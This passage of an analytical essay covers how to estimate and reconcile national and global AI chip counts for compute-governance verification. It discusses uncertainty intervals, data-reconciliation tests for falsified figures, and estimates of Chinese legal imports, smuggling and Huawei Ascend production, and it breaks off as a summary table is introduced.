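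Simulations can also produce physically impossible results. In about 5 percent of Epoch AI's draws for 2025, the four leading US chip designers used more high-bandwidth memory than the world supplied. These draws show that the model lets memory use and supply vary freely, even though supply physically limits use.

### Why the upper end of the interval is farther away

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. It is as likely to exceed 1.5 times its median as to fall below its median divided by 1.5. For a median of 100,000 chips, those limits are 150,000 and 67,000, so the upper limit is 50,000 above the median and the lower limit only 33,000 below it. Epoch AI's typical 90% interval for chip sales has roughly this shape.

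Log-normal distributions suit chip estimates because the calculations are mostly multiplication and division, and because prices and quantities can't be negative. The result can be skewed even if the inputs are symmetric. For example, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each, 50,000 if the price is $10,000 lower, and 25,000 if it is $10,000 higher.

Adding the medians for separate years doesn't generally give the median for the whole period. Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power smuggled into China are 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, which add up to 639,000, but its median for the two years together is 663,000. The combined median is higher because the distributions are skewed, with high values farther from the median than low ones. Adding the lower and upper bounds of the yearly intervals gives a range of 253,000 to 1.71 million. The interval for both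 years together is narrower, at 294,000 to 1.59 million, because one year's error can partly offset the other's.

An analyst also has to decide which 90% of the results to report. The usual interval leaves out 5% at each end. JCGM also allows the shortest interval that contains 90%, which for a skewed distribution includes more low values and fewer high ones. One part of the smuggling model has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. For a log-normal distribution with a similar median and spread, the shortest 90% interval would be roughly 110,000 to 1.7 million. An inspector worried about a large hidden stock should use the usual interval, because the shortest one leaves out more of the high values.

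### Finding the input that matters most

To find an input's share of the variance, an analyst can multiply its σ by its effect on the result, square the product and divide by the total variance. In a simulation, it is often easier to fix the input at its median, rerun the model and see how much the variance falls.

Either method becomes ambiguous if two inputs are correlated, because their covariance belongs to both inputs. The guide's solution is to list the common cause as a separate input. If die yield and packaging yield are both low on a new production line, the budget can include one entry for how mature the production is and separate entries for the remaining error in each yield.

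The most important input for one quarter may not be the most important for a year. The table below extends the B200 budget to four equal quarters. It assumes that the analyst uses the same wafer price, die layout and yields all year, and that the error in TSMC's B200 revenue is independent from quarter to quarter.

| Input | Share of variance, one quarter | Share of variance, full year |
|---|---|---|
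| TSMC's revenue from B200 wafers | 38% | 13% |
| Price per wafer | 11% | 16% |
| Dies per wafer | 4% | 5% |
| Die yield | 32% | 45% |
| Packaging yield | 15% | 21% |
| **Total σ** | **20%** | **17%** |

The annual σ is 17 percent, but it would be 10 percent if all the errors were independent from quarter to quarter. The shared errors also make the two yields more useful to an inspector than TSMC's B200 revenue. Knowing both yields would reduce the annual σ to 10 percent, whereas knowing the revenue exactly would reduce it only to 16 percent, because errors in revenue largely cancel over the year.

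### Errors outside every input range

A simulation combines only the uncertainties the analyst includes, so it cannot account for omitted companies, such as the smaller chip designers missing from Epoch AI's data. One of them, Intel, gave a sales target of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips for 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. Epoch AI doubts that Intel met this target, since the company wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, though most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

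Omissions like these can only make the estimate too low, so widening the interval on both sides is the wrong remedy. The guide advises correcting for a known bias instead. If the missing designers account for 0 to 10 percent of the true total, an estimate of 20 million H100e implies a total of 20 to 22.2 million. The analyst should therefore raise the central estimate to about 21 million and then add some uncertainty around it.

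The structure of the model can also be wrong, and running more simulations would not correct an error such as Epoch AI's guess about the two Trainium2 campuses. Comparing the parts with a known total helps only a little, because the difference can have several causes. Epoch AI's component tables have an "Other" row for supply that it can't assign to the four designers it tracks, but this row combines demand from other companies, unused capacity, unrecorded inventory and errors in the model.

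Nuclear accountants can calculate a measurement's uncertainty from the bottom up, by combining every known source of error, or from the top down, by comparing different measurements of the same item. If the measurements disagree by more than the bottom-up calculation predicts, Bonner and colleagues call the excess "dark uncertainty". It can be large when inspectors take portable detectors to a plant, because conditions there vary and the items often differ from the ones used for calibration.

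### How much to widen the interval

The top-down approach suggests a way to estimate how much uncertainty a chip model is missing:

extra σ = √(observed error² − modelled σ²)

Epoch AI's original estimates for Hopper, Blackwell and Trainium2 differed from the disclosed counts by 8, 15 and 79 percent. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error, measured in logarithms) is about 35 percent. Epoch AI's usual interval corresponds to a σ of about 21 percent, so the extra σ would be 28 percent. But nearly all of the error comes from Trainium2. Without it, the typical error is 13 percent, which is less than the 21 percent the model predicts, so the formula gives no reason to widen the interval.

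This example shows why critics could call such widening arbitrary. With three comparisons, the estimate of the typical error is uncertain by about half, and the answer depends heavily on whether Trainium2 is a fair guide to other chips. Widening by judgement has the same problem. Epoch AI thought $35,000 to $40,000 was a reasonable middle-50% range for the price of a GB200 and widened it to $33,000 to $42,000. A log-normal distribution with a middle half of $35,000 to $40,000 would have a 90% interval of about $32,000 to $44,000, so by this standard the range should have been a little wider. In a dispute over an agreement, the accused government would also have an incentive to argue for wide intervals, and its accusers for narrow ones.

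Leaving out the extra uncertainty is just as arbitrary, though, because it assumes that the model has no structural errors. Under the measurement guide, expert judgement is a legitimate source of uncertainty estimates and can be as reliable as statistics from a small sample. Even with ten observations, an estimate of σ is uncertain by 24 percent. The best compromise is probably to give structural error its own line in the budget, publish the interval with and without it, and agree on the method before anyone knows which country will come under suspicion.

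Widening the interval works badly for a secret factory, which probably doesn't exist but would matter a great deal if it did. Suppose the estimate for a country is 2 million H100e, with a σ of 300,000 and normal errors, and analysts see a 5% chance that a hidden factory has made another 200,000. Including the factory in the simulation raises the upper end of the 90% interval only from 2.49 million to 2.51 million, yet 200,000 H100e could support six 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Analysts should therefore report the factory as a separate scenario, with its own probability and size, so that inspectors can look for evidence of it directly.

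## Reconciling independent data streams

Analysts can count the same AI chips from revenue, packaging or memory, but the counts never quite agree. Chemical engineers have long had the same problem. Total measured flow into a tank should equal total measured flow out, but every meter is slightly wrong. In data reconciliation, engineers adjust all the readings by the smallest amount that makes them balance, then check whether the adjustments are too large to be due to chance. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, reviewed the statistics behind this method, most of which carry over to chips.

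### The smallest adjustment that balances the account

Reconciliation looks for adjusted values that satisfy the balance and make this sum as small as possible:

sum of ((adjusted value − original value) ÷ σ)²

Because each adjustment is divided by the figure's σ, uncertain figures change more than precise ones. If the errors are correlated, the formula uses the full covariance matrix instead of separate σs.

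In the following invented example, three methods estimate how many AI chips the world made in a year.

| Method | Estimate (millions) | σ | Weight (1 ÷ σ²) | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.0 | 0.6 | 2.8 | −0.41 |
| Packaging | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | +0.39 |
| Memory | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | +0.09 |

The balance here is simply that all three adjusted values must be equal, so the answer is a weighted average:

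(2.8 × 6.0 + 2.0 × 5.2 + 4.0 × 5.5) ÷ 8.8 = 5.59 million

σ = 1 ÷ √8.8 = 0.34 million

The combined estimate has a 90% interval of 5.03 to 6.14 million. It is more precise than any of the three separate estimates, of which the memory estimate has the smallest σ.

The minimised sum, here 0.81, also tests whether the estimates agree. If the σs are right and the errors are independent and normal, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution set by the number of independent checks. Three estimates of one unknown number leave two checks, so the sum would exceed 5.99 only 5 percent of the time. A sum of 0.81 or more would occur 67 percent of the time, so the three estimates agree well. A sum above the 5.99 cut-off would suggest what engineers call a gross error, such as a broken meter or a leak.

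A chemical plant typically records its meters every few minutes, so engineers can calculate each σ from the data. For chips, most σs are matters of judgement, and the test's reliability depends on how good that judgement is. Doubling every σ divides the sum by four, so an analyst who widens all the intervals to be safe makes a gross error harder to find.

### The limit on what averaging gains

Suppose that part of each σ in the example comes from an error of 0.3 million that all three methods share. They might all rely on the same product mix, for instance, and assuming too many large, expensive chips would lower all three counts. Removing the shared part leaves variances of 0.27, 0.40 and 0.16. The best estimate is still 5.59 million, but

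σ² = 1 ÷ (1/0.27 + 1/0.40 + 1/0.16) + 0.3² = 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17

so σ is 0.41 million instead of 0.34. Combining the methods now brings about half the improvement over the memory estimate that it did before. As with quarterly estimates that share a price error, adding more would help little. Even a hundred methods as good as the memory one would give a σ of 0.30 million, which is the shared error itself.

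The chi-squared test can't detect an error shared by all three estimates, because it depends only on the differences between them. If all three were a million too low, they would agree as well as they do now.

### How a false figure spreads

Suppose that memory makers hide some of their sales, which lowers the memory estimate from 5.5 to 4.5 million chips, and that the errors are again independent. The combined estimate falls from 5.59 to 5.13 million. The sum rises to 3.7, which is still below the cut-off, so the false estimate passes the test. Least squares then raises the memory estimate by 0.63 million and lowers the revenue estimate, which was not falsified, by 0.87 million. The revenue estimate moves further because the memory estimate has the smaller σ. The test would have a 90 percent chance of catching the deception only if the memory estimate were wrong by about 2.4 million chips.

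A larger lie is easier to detect, but it can still be hard to tell which figure is false. If the memory estimate falls to 3.5 million, the sum is 11 and the test detects the discrepancy. Tamhane and Mah recommend then dividing each adjustment by its own σ to find the false figure. With three figures, a score above about 2.4 is suspicious. Memory scores 3.2, but the revenue figure, which was not falsified, also scores 2.7. An inspector can also leave out one figure at a time. Revenue and packaging agree when memory is left out, while packaging and memory still narrowly disagree when revenue is left out. This points to memory, but an inspector would want more evidence before accusing anyone.

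More balances make it easier to locate an error. Tamhane and Mah give the example of a process unit with two pipes in and two pipes out. If the engineers balance only the total flow, the discrepancy is an unremarkable 0.63σ and all four meters get the same score, so they can't tell which is wrong. But the pipes carry a mixture of three chemicals in known proportions, and balancing each chemical gives three checks instead of one. The combined test statistic is then 8.46, above the cut-off of 7.81, and two of the meters stand out. Testing the three balances one at a time still finds nothing, because the errors in those two meters nearly cancel. A chip analyst could similarly add balances for each chip model or component.

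A national chip account usually has only one balance, and in that case each figure's adjustment is

adjustment = residual × its σ² ÷ (sum of all the σ²)

The invented country's records imply a closing stock of 2.0 million H100e, but inspectors counted only 1.8 million in its data centres. In this example, σ is 100,000 each for the opening stock and imports, and 50,000 each for production and the inspectors' count. Exports and retirements are assumed to be exact. The residual of 200,000 then has a σ of 158,000, so it could easily be due to chance. Reconciliation lowers the opening stock and imports by 80,000 each, lowers production by 20,000 and raises the count by 20,000, so that the account balances at 1.82 million.

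If the government had hidden 200,000 chips, every original figure could have been right, and reconciling them would have removed the only sign of the missing chips. Inspectors should therefore keep the original residual on record and test it before they adjust any figures.

### Each unknown flow uses up a check

An analyst who suspects unreported production can add it to the model as an unknown. In the three-method example, suppose that some memory went into chips that appear in neither the revenue nor the packaging data. The memory estimate of 5.5 million then covers both reported and unreported chips. Revenue and packaging alone give 5.66 million reported chips, so the estimate of unreported chips is 5.5 − 5.66 = −0.16 million, with a σ of 0.68 million. That is consistent with no unreported chips or with several hundred thousand. Only the check between revenue and packaging remains, because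 the unknown can take whatever value makes the memory estimate agree with the other two.

If a national account has only one balance, adding an unknown hidden flow removes its only check, because a hidden flow of the right size will explain any residual. The analyst gets an estimate of the hidden chips but can no longer test whether the other figures are right.

If nobody can measure how many chips move from Malaysia to China, an analyst can check the two countries' combined stock but not how it is divided. Engineers face the same limit when they can't measure the flow between two parts of a plant, so they treat the parts as one and check only what enters and leaves the pair. If chips also move unseen from Singapore to Malaysia and from Singapore to China, the three unmeasured routes form a loop, and no amount of data on other routes would determine the flow on any of the three.

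### Memory, packaging and wafers in 2025

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its components dataset compares two largely separate sets of data. Estimates of chip sales and inventories show how many parts Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon needed. Memory makers' revenue, reported packaging capacity and TSMC's wafer revenue show how many parts were available. The results for 2025 were:

| Component | Used by the four designers | Unattributed |
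|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | About 90% of $35 billion | About 10% |
| TSMC's CoWoS capacity | About 87% | About 13% |
| Advanced logic wafers | About 10% | About 90% |

The memory and packaging figures give an upper limit on how many chips a hidden programme could have produced with newly made HBM and TSMC's packaging. It could have used at most the unattributed tenth of the memory and eighth of the packaging. Less than that was available, because smaller AI chip designers also used part of both, and some of the packaging capacity was probably idle.

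The wafer figure barely limits how large a secret AI chip programme could be. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI chip designers combined. A secret programme as large as all four together would have needed only a ninth of the unattributed wafers, and an analyst could easily mistake that share for phone chips.

Even the tighter limits apply only to chips that use these parts. A chip packaged in China with memory bought a year earlier would fall outside both.

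The unattributed share is also much less certain than the share in use, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. In 5 percent of Epoch AI's draws, the four designers need more HBM than the world supplied. If the errors are roughly normal, this implies a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the unattributed share could be anywhere from zero to 20 percent, or up to $7 billion of memory.

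The research firm TrendForce attributes 68 percent of HBM to Nvidia, 10 percent to AMD, 9 percent to Google and 8 percent to Amazon, while Epoch AI's figures are 69, 7, 8 and 6 percent. No company's share differs by more than three percentage points. But TrendForce's shares add up to 95 percent and Epoch AI's to 90, so the unattributed share is twice as large in Epoch AI's figures.

Any error in Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales would affect all three rows of the table, so the rows are not independent checks. If Epoch AI has underestimated Nvidia's HBM use by 15 percent, as it did the number of Blackwells, Nvidia's true share would be 82 percent and the four designers would have used 102 percent of the world's HBM. That is impossible, so either the memory market was larger than estimated, the memory was cheaper, or Nvidia's use was lower than the 15 percent correction implies. A full reconciliation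 would adjust all three, and the memory data would help to correct the chip count.

Other analysts' estimates of packaging use give some support to Epoch AI's, though it is hard to tell how independent they are. For 2024, JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. They agree less well on Google's chips. JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom used 70,000 wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, while Epoch AI estimated 51,000 and 81,000 for Google. JP Morgan's figures may include chips that Broadcom makes for other customers, but its method isn't public. Epoch AI also compares its results with market shares from the industry website SemiWiki, but SemiWiki is one of its main sources for TSMC's total capacity, so a mistake there could affect both the estimate and the check.

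### The missing memory of late 2024

In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers' chips accounted for only 64 percent of the world's HBM. The unattributed 36 percent (about 38 percent in Epoch AI's *FAQ*) was worth about $2.65 billion. The United States was about to restrict HBM exports to China, and news reports described Chinese companies stockpiling it.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million stacks of HBM to China in December alone. Epoch AI assumes that each stack held 16 gigabytes, as in Huawei's Ascend 910B, and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte:

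7 million × 16 × $12 to $15 = $1.3 to $1.7 billion

That is half to two-thirds of the unattributed memory. After the controls took effect, the unattributed share fell to 15 percent, or about $940 million, in the first quarter of 2025.

The later fall in unattributed HBM is better evidence of stockpiling than the 36 percent share. The four designers used roughly 64 to 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, so about a third was unattributed even in quarters without a deadline. The unattributed amount rose from at most $1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth because the whole market grew. Nvidia's move to Blackwell chips, which use more memory, may also have caused some of the fall.

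An inspector would still have learned from the residual that a large amount of memory was unaccounted for, though not why. The shipping estimate suggested where to look. The stockpile also weakened later checks, because Chinese companies could use the memory in 2025 without buying any that year.

### The H20s that Nvidia could not sell

Two counts of Nvidia's unsold H20s allow a cleaner comparison because they come from quite different evidence. For one count, Epoch AI converted the $1.9 billion inventory write-down into 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a production cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 each. The write-down was part of a $4.5 billion charge, and Nvidia's quarterly filing attributes the other $2.6 billion to orders the company had already placed with suppliers. Only the inventory represents chips that existed, so dividing the whole charge by the same unit cost would give an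 inflated count of 1.4 to 1.7 million.

The other figure comes from a July 2025 Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia orders 300000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*, which cited unnamed sources who put Nvidia's existing H20 inventory at 600,000 to 700,000. That figure didn't depend on an estimate of production costs, so its agreement with the first figure is good evidence that Epoch AI's cost estimate for the H20 is about right.

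The H20 calculation is weaker evidence for the rest of Epoch AI's model, because the H20 uses an older and more reliable type of packaging than Blackwell chips, whose yields are much less certain. The calculation also assumes that the $1.9 billion inventory consisted of finished chips. If some were half-finished, the same dollar value would represent more chips.

Like the unsold H200s, these 650,000 H20s used up parts without appearing in sales, so without Nvidia's disclosure they could have been mistaken for secret production. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM, so at $12 to $15 per gigabyte they contained roughly $750 million to $940 million of memory in total. Leaving them out would have raised the unattributed HBM for late 2024 and early 2025 from $3.6 billion to about $4.4 billion.

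Estimating chip numbers from a write-down can also lead to double counting. AMD wrote off $800 million of its MI308X chips in 2025, then reversed $360 million of this when it received export licences and sold some of the chips. Epoch AI removed those sales from its usual count because the write-down already covered the same chips.

### Two estimates of the same smuggling

Epoch AI's April 2026 report on smuggling into China estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations into chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Every smuggled chip should pass through both diversion and resale, so the two estimates should agree.

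The diversion and resale estimates agree, with medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e respectively, but their intervals are so wide that agreement is a weak check. A test at the 5 percent level would detect a discrepancy only if one estimate were more than six times the other.

To combine the two estimates, Epoch AI drew one value from each distribution in each simulation run and averaged them, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it rests on more specific cases. The table compares the result with three alternatives, calculated by treating both distributions as log-normal.

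| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion alone | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale alone | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Averaging the draws (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Weighting by precision, independent errors | 600,000 | 270,000–1.3 million |
| Weighting by precision, correlation of 0.5 | 600,000 | 230,000–1.6 million |
| Choosing one estimate at random in each run (60% diversion) | 590,000 | 190,000–1.9 million |

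Weighting by precision is least squares applied to logarithms, and it is the right choice if both estimates measure the same thing and their errors are independent. Averaging the draws gives a higher median because both distributions are skewed. It also narrows the interval, but only if the draws are independent. A 60–40 weighting with independent draws nearly reproduces Epoch AI's published result. If high draws from one estimate always coincided with high draws from the other, the same weighting would give an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

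Choosing one estimate at random in each run makes sense when an analyst suspects that one of the two methods is simply wrong. It barely improves precision, because a second estimate can't narrow the range if the analyst doesn't know which one to believe.

Epoch AI also accounts for a different kind of correlation within the resale estimate, between periods of the same year. It makes one draw for all of 2024 but splits 2025 into the months before, during and after the US ban on H20 sales, because vendors seem to have sold more during the ban. If the three draws for 2025 were independent, that year would look more certain than 2024 only because the model splits it into more periods.

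Treating the errors in the three periods of 2025 as independent would let them partly cancel, making the annual total look too certain. Each run of Epoch AI's simulation therefore multiplies all three periods by the same random factor, with a σ of 0.5 in logarithms, so a typical shock raises or lowers the whole year by a factor of about 1.6. For example, if three equal periods are each uncertain by a factor of two, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 with independent errors and 1.9 with the shared shock. Epoch AI chose the size of the shock to make the spread for 2025 match that for 2024, so the width of the 2025 interval is partly an assumption.

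### Do the two sides share their evidence?

The two smuggling estimates should count many of the same chips, but it is a problem if they rely on the same evidence, because a broker who exaggerates to a journalist could then raise both. Five cases appear on both of Epoch AI's lists, but they cover only about 9,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the diversion cases.

Two much larger cases, the alleged diversion of servers made by Supermicro and the chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, make up nearly 90 percent of the diversion list. The *Financial Times* investigation that shaped the resale estimate for mid-2025 also repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, so the diversion list and the resale estimate may share more evidence than the five cases suggest.

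The resale estimate also uses CNAS's range for the number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) and its usual range for sales per vendor. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) used reporting by six news outlets to estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. CNAS also found 132 online listings in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

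The detection rate, by contrast, affects only the diversion side. Epoch AI thinks between 10 and 80 percent of diversion has come to light, so the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at the low end as at the high end. The resale estimate doesn't use this rate, so it adds some information. But the two sides rely on similar reporting, so the table row with a correlation of 0.5 is probably a better guide than the row with independent errors, though nobody has measured the correlation.

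### Reconciling by judgement

Researchers who trace materials through the economy often reconcile their figures by hand, choosing whichever source seems most reliable or fits best. Kopec, Allwood and colleagues (2015), in *A General Nonlinear Least Squares Data Reconciliation and Estimation Method*, developed a formal alternative and applied it to an earlier study of the world's steel. Their method allows conflicting figures for the same flow and weights each source by a quality score from 1 to 100. The result was measurably better than the earlier study's manual solution. The scores are still judgements, but other researchers can see them and try different ones.

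Epoch AI manually adjusted its estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips to fit Nvidia's own statements about its revenue. The *Methodology* for its dataset on chip owners starts with analysts' estimates for 2024, which gave Microsoft 21 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue and Amazon and Google 8 percent each. Oracle presumably had less than 8 percent, so the four together had less than 45 percent. But Nvidia said large cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to mean these four, provided about 50 percent in most of 2025. Epoch AI closed the gap mainly by raising the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle, and left Microsoft at 21 percent because Microsoft's capital spending suggested a stable share.

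If every share had a σ of 10 percent of its own value, least squares would have assigned about 70 percent of the adjustment to Microsoft, only because it is the largest customer. Epoch AI's solution is more plausible because it uses evidence that this calculation leaves out. But another analyst with the same evidence could have chosen different adjustments, and in a dispute over an agreement each side would probably choose the ones that suited it. Inspectors could avoid this by entering the capital-spending evidence as a smaller σ for Microsoft's share. Least squares would then leave that share nearly unchanged, and anyone who disagreed could challenge the σ.

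## A worked account for one country: China

China gets its AI chips from legal imports, its own chip designers and smugglers, and each source leaves different records. Without a physical count, analysts have to add up estimates of these flows.

### Legal and smuggled imports

Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has legally bought 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips since 2022. More than half of that is H20s. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, and Epoch AI converts that amount to roughly 1.5 million chips, or about 220,000 H100e. The other 180,000 H100e are A100s sold before the first export controls in October 2022, plus A800s and H800s, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips.

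Nvidia never published its A800 and H800 sales, but they can be roughly checked against prices. At the middle of the price ranges given earlier, $1 billion bought about 26,000 H100e of A100s or A800s, or 34,000 H100e of H800s, so the 180,000 H100e would have cost between $5.3 billion and $7.0 billion. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the think tank CSIS, puts Nvidia's sales to China in the year to October 2023 at more than $9 billion, though this includes sales of chips that few people use for AI. The estimate is therefore plausible, but the mix of models is a guess. Assuming a σ of 10 percent for the H20s and 25 percent for the older chips gives the legal total a σ of 50,000 H100e.

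A count by the market research firm IDC is much harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025 alone. Epoch AI's figures imply about 500,000 legal H20s and 280,000 smuggled chips that year, which leaves 1.4 million cards unexplained. Many may be weaker models that Epoch AI doesn't track. If the unexplained cards were as powerful as H20s on average, they would add 210,000 H100e, half the entire legal estimate. IDC also counted 160,000 AMD cards, or about 24,000 H100e if each is rated as an H20.

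Smuggled chips add 660,000 H100e, the combined median of the diversion and resale estimates.

### Counts of Huawei's output

Huawei sold two main AI chips in 2025. The Ascend 910B has one large logic die and counts as about 0.35 H100e, while the 910C has two and counts as nearly 0.8. The table uses Epoch AI's rates to convert each published count for 2025 into H100e.

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | H100e |
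|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000, mix not given | 70,000–150,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs | 530,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs | 550,000 |
| IDC | 812,000, mix not given | 280,000–620,000 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, which excludes the total implied by Bernstein's mix of chips. The two firms' unit counts differ by only about 13 percent, but Bernstein assumes far fewer 910Cs. Epoch AI chose SemiAnalysis's higher figure for the 910C because SemiAnalysis published much more detail, whereas the other analysts' numbers appeared only in press reports. That is a reasonable way to choose a central estimate, but the interval should allow for Bernstein being right. An interval of Epoch AI's usual width, with the upper bound twice the lower, would run from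 375,000 to 750,000 and include that total.

The sources may disagree partly because they count different things. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives SemiAnalysis's figures, which include chips with dies from either TSMC or the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. IDC counts cards shipped, and the Commerce Department may count only fully domestic chips. Patel and colleagues reject the department's figure because SMIC could make far more than 200,000 Ascends with a small share of its capacity, but this doesn't show that Huawei actually made more.

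Converting to H100e adds an uncertainty that none of these counts reflects. Huawei has not published an 8-bit rating for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes that it runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. In a later analysis, Epoch AI notes that the chip has no native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. This gives about the same rating. If the 910C gained no speed from 8-bit arithmetic, the estimate for 2025 would fall from 530,000 to about 300,000 H100e.

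### Dies and memory stored for later

Huawei built many of these chips from foreign parts that it had stockpiled. According to Epoch AI, it bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, despite US export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a CSIS figure of more than 2 million. The 900,000-die difference between these estimates would be enough for 450,000 910Cs before packaging losses, or about 350,000 H100e.

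The Ascends that SemiAnalysis counted in 2024 and 2025 contain about 2.0 million dies. If 80 percent of packages worked, Huawei needed 2.5 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies could therefore have supplied all of those chips without any dies from SMIC. SMIC did make some Ascend dies, but an estimate based on its wafer output alone could have missed most of Huawei's production. For the same reason, the Commerce Department's figure could be about right for fully domestic chips and far too low for the total.

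Memory limited production more tightly than dies did. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Each 910C takes eight stacks, so that figure leaves no room for packaging failures. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, the same memory makes 1.3 million 910Cs. They also estimate that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 with enough memory for all its dies. An analyst who counted only dies would have overestimated that year's output by 46 percent.

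To find how much memory was left for 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile, at 16 gigabytes per stack:

received: 13 million × 16 × 0.8 = 166 million gigabytes

used: (300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million gigabytes

Huawei made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 through 2025. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. This result depends heavily on the share of the stockpile that Huawei is assumed to have received. If it got 70 percent, enough remained for only 150,000 910Cs, and if it got 90 percent, enough for 410,000.

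If the stockpile estimate is right, a lower chip count for 2025 mostly moves chips into 2026, because the unused memory would still be available. Bernstein's mix of chips would have used about 28 million gigabytes less memory than Epoch AI's. Huawei could have used that memory to make 175,000 more 910Cs in 2026, or about 135,000 H100e, which is nearly the whole gap between the two estimates. An account that stopped at the end of 2025 and left out unused parts would miss this.

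### SMIC's capacity and yield

CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at 20,000 wafers a month and its yield at around 20 percent, according to TrendForce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimated capacity at nearly 50,000 wafers a month for 2025. Patel and colleagues' "conservative" estimate is 45,000 by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The larger figures cover all of SMIC's processes at 7 nm and below, which may explain part of the difference.

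About 77 of the 910C's 665 mm² dies fit on a wafer. With 20,000 wafers a month, a 20 percent die yield and an 80 percent packaging yield, SMIC could supply 1.5 million 910Cs a year if it made nothing else. With 45,000 wafers a month and a 40 percent die yield, it could supply 6.7 million. But SMIC has used most of this capacity for other products, such as phone processors, and nobody outside the companies knows the exact split. Published calculations also need checking. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but that many wafers have room for only 1.5 million dies of this size, working or not.

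Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, makes much better use of a wafer because its two dies are smaller, at about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, a 70 percent yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. At the same defect density, the exponential yield formula gives 18 percent for a 665 mm² die, close to CSIS's figure, and 35 percent for a 400 mm² die. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so good dies per wafer rise from about 14 to 48. Each 950 die is less powerful, but each wafer still provides more than twice as much computing power.

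Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026. At these yields, making them would take roughly 4,600 wafers a month, less than a quarter of SMIC's capacity even by CSIS's estimate. SMIC would still have enough wafers if the true yield were half as high, so its capacity sets a limit far above what Huawei is likely to produce.

### Cambricon and other Chinese designers

Cambricon's chips are a small and fairly well documented part of the total. After removing small embedded chips from the company's reported sales, Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 25,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. At 0.26 H100e each, the chips from both years add up to about 35,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty is in the 0.26 rating. Using the chip's reported 16-bit speed instead of its 8-bit speed would raise the total to about 47,000 H100e.

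The evidence on the other designers is mostly IDC's count. *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes* reports 265,000 cards from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and 116,000 from Baidu's Kunlunxin in 2025, with smaller numbers from Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. Subtracting Huawei and Cambricon from IDC's total of 1.65 million Chinese cards leaves about 720,000. The average computing power of these cards is unknown. If it were 0.2 H100e, give or take a factor of two, they would total about 145,000 H100e, with a range of 70,000 to 290,000.

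Another research firm, DIGITIMES, forecasts 2.123 million high-end Chinese accelerators for data centres in 2026. That is an increase of 136 percent, which implies 900,000 in 2025, less than the sum of IDC's figures for Huawei and Cambricon alone. DIGITIMES must be using a narrower definition or a lower count for Huawei, and either could mean that the 145,000 is too high.

### Adding up the account

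The table uses the wider interval for Huawei in 2025. It also deducts 20,000 H100e for retired chips, about a tenth of the legal Nvidia chips that predate the H20. The last two columns show each line's contribution to the variance of the total, first assuming independent errors and then assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of every pair of lines, excluding retirements.

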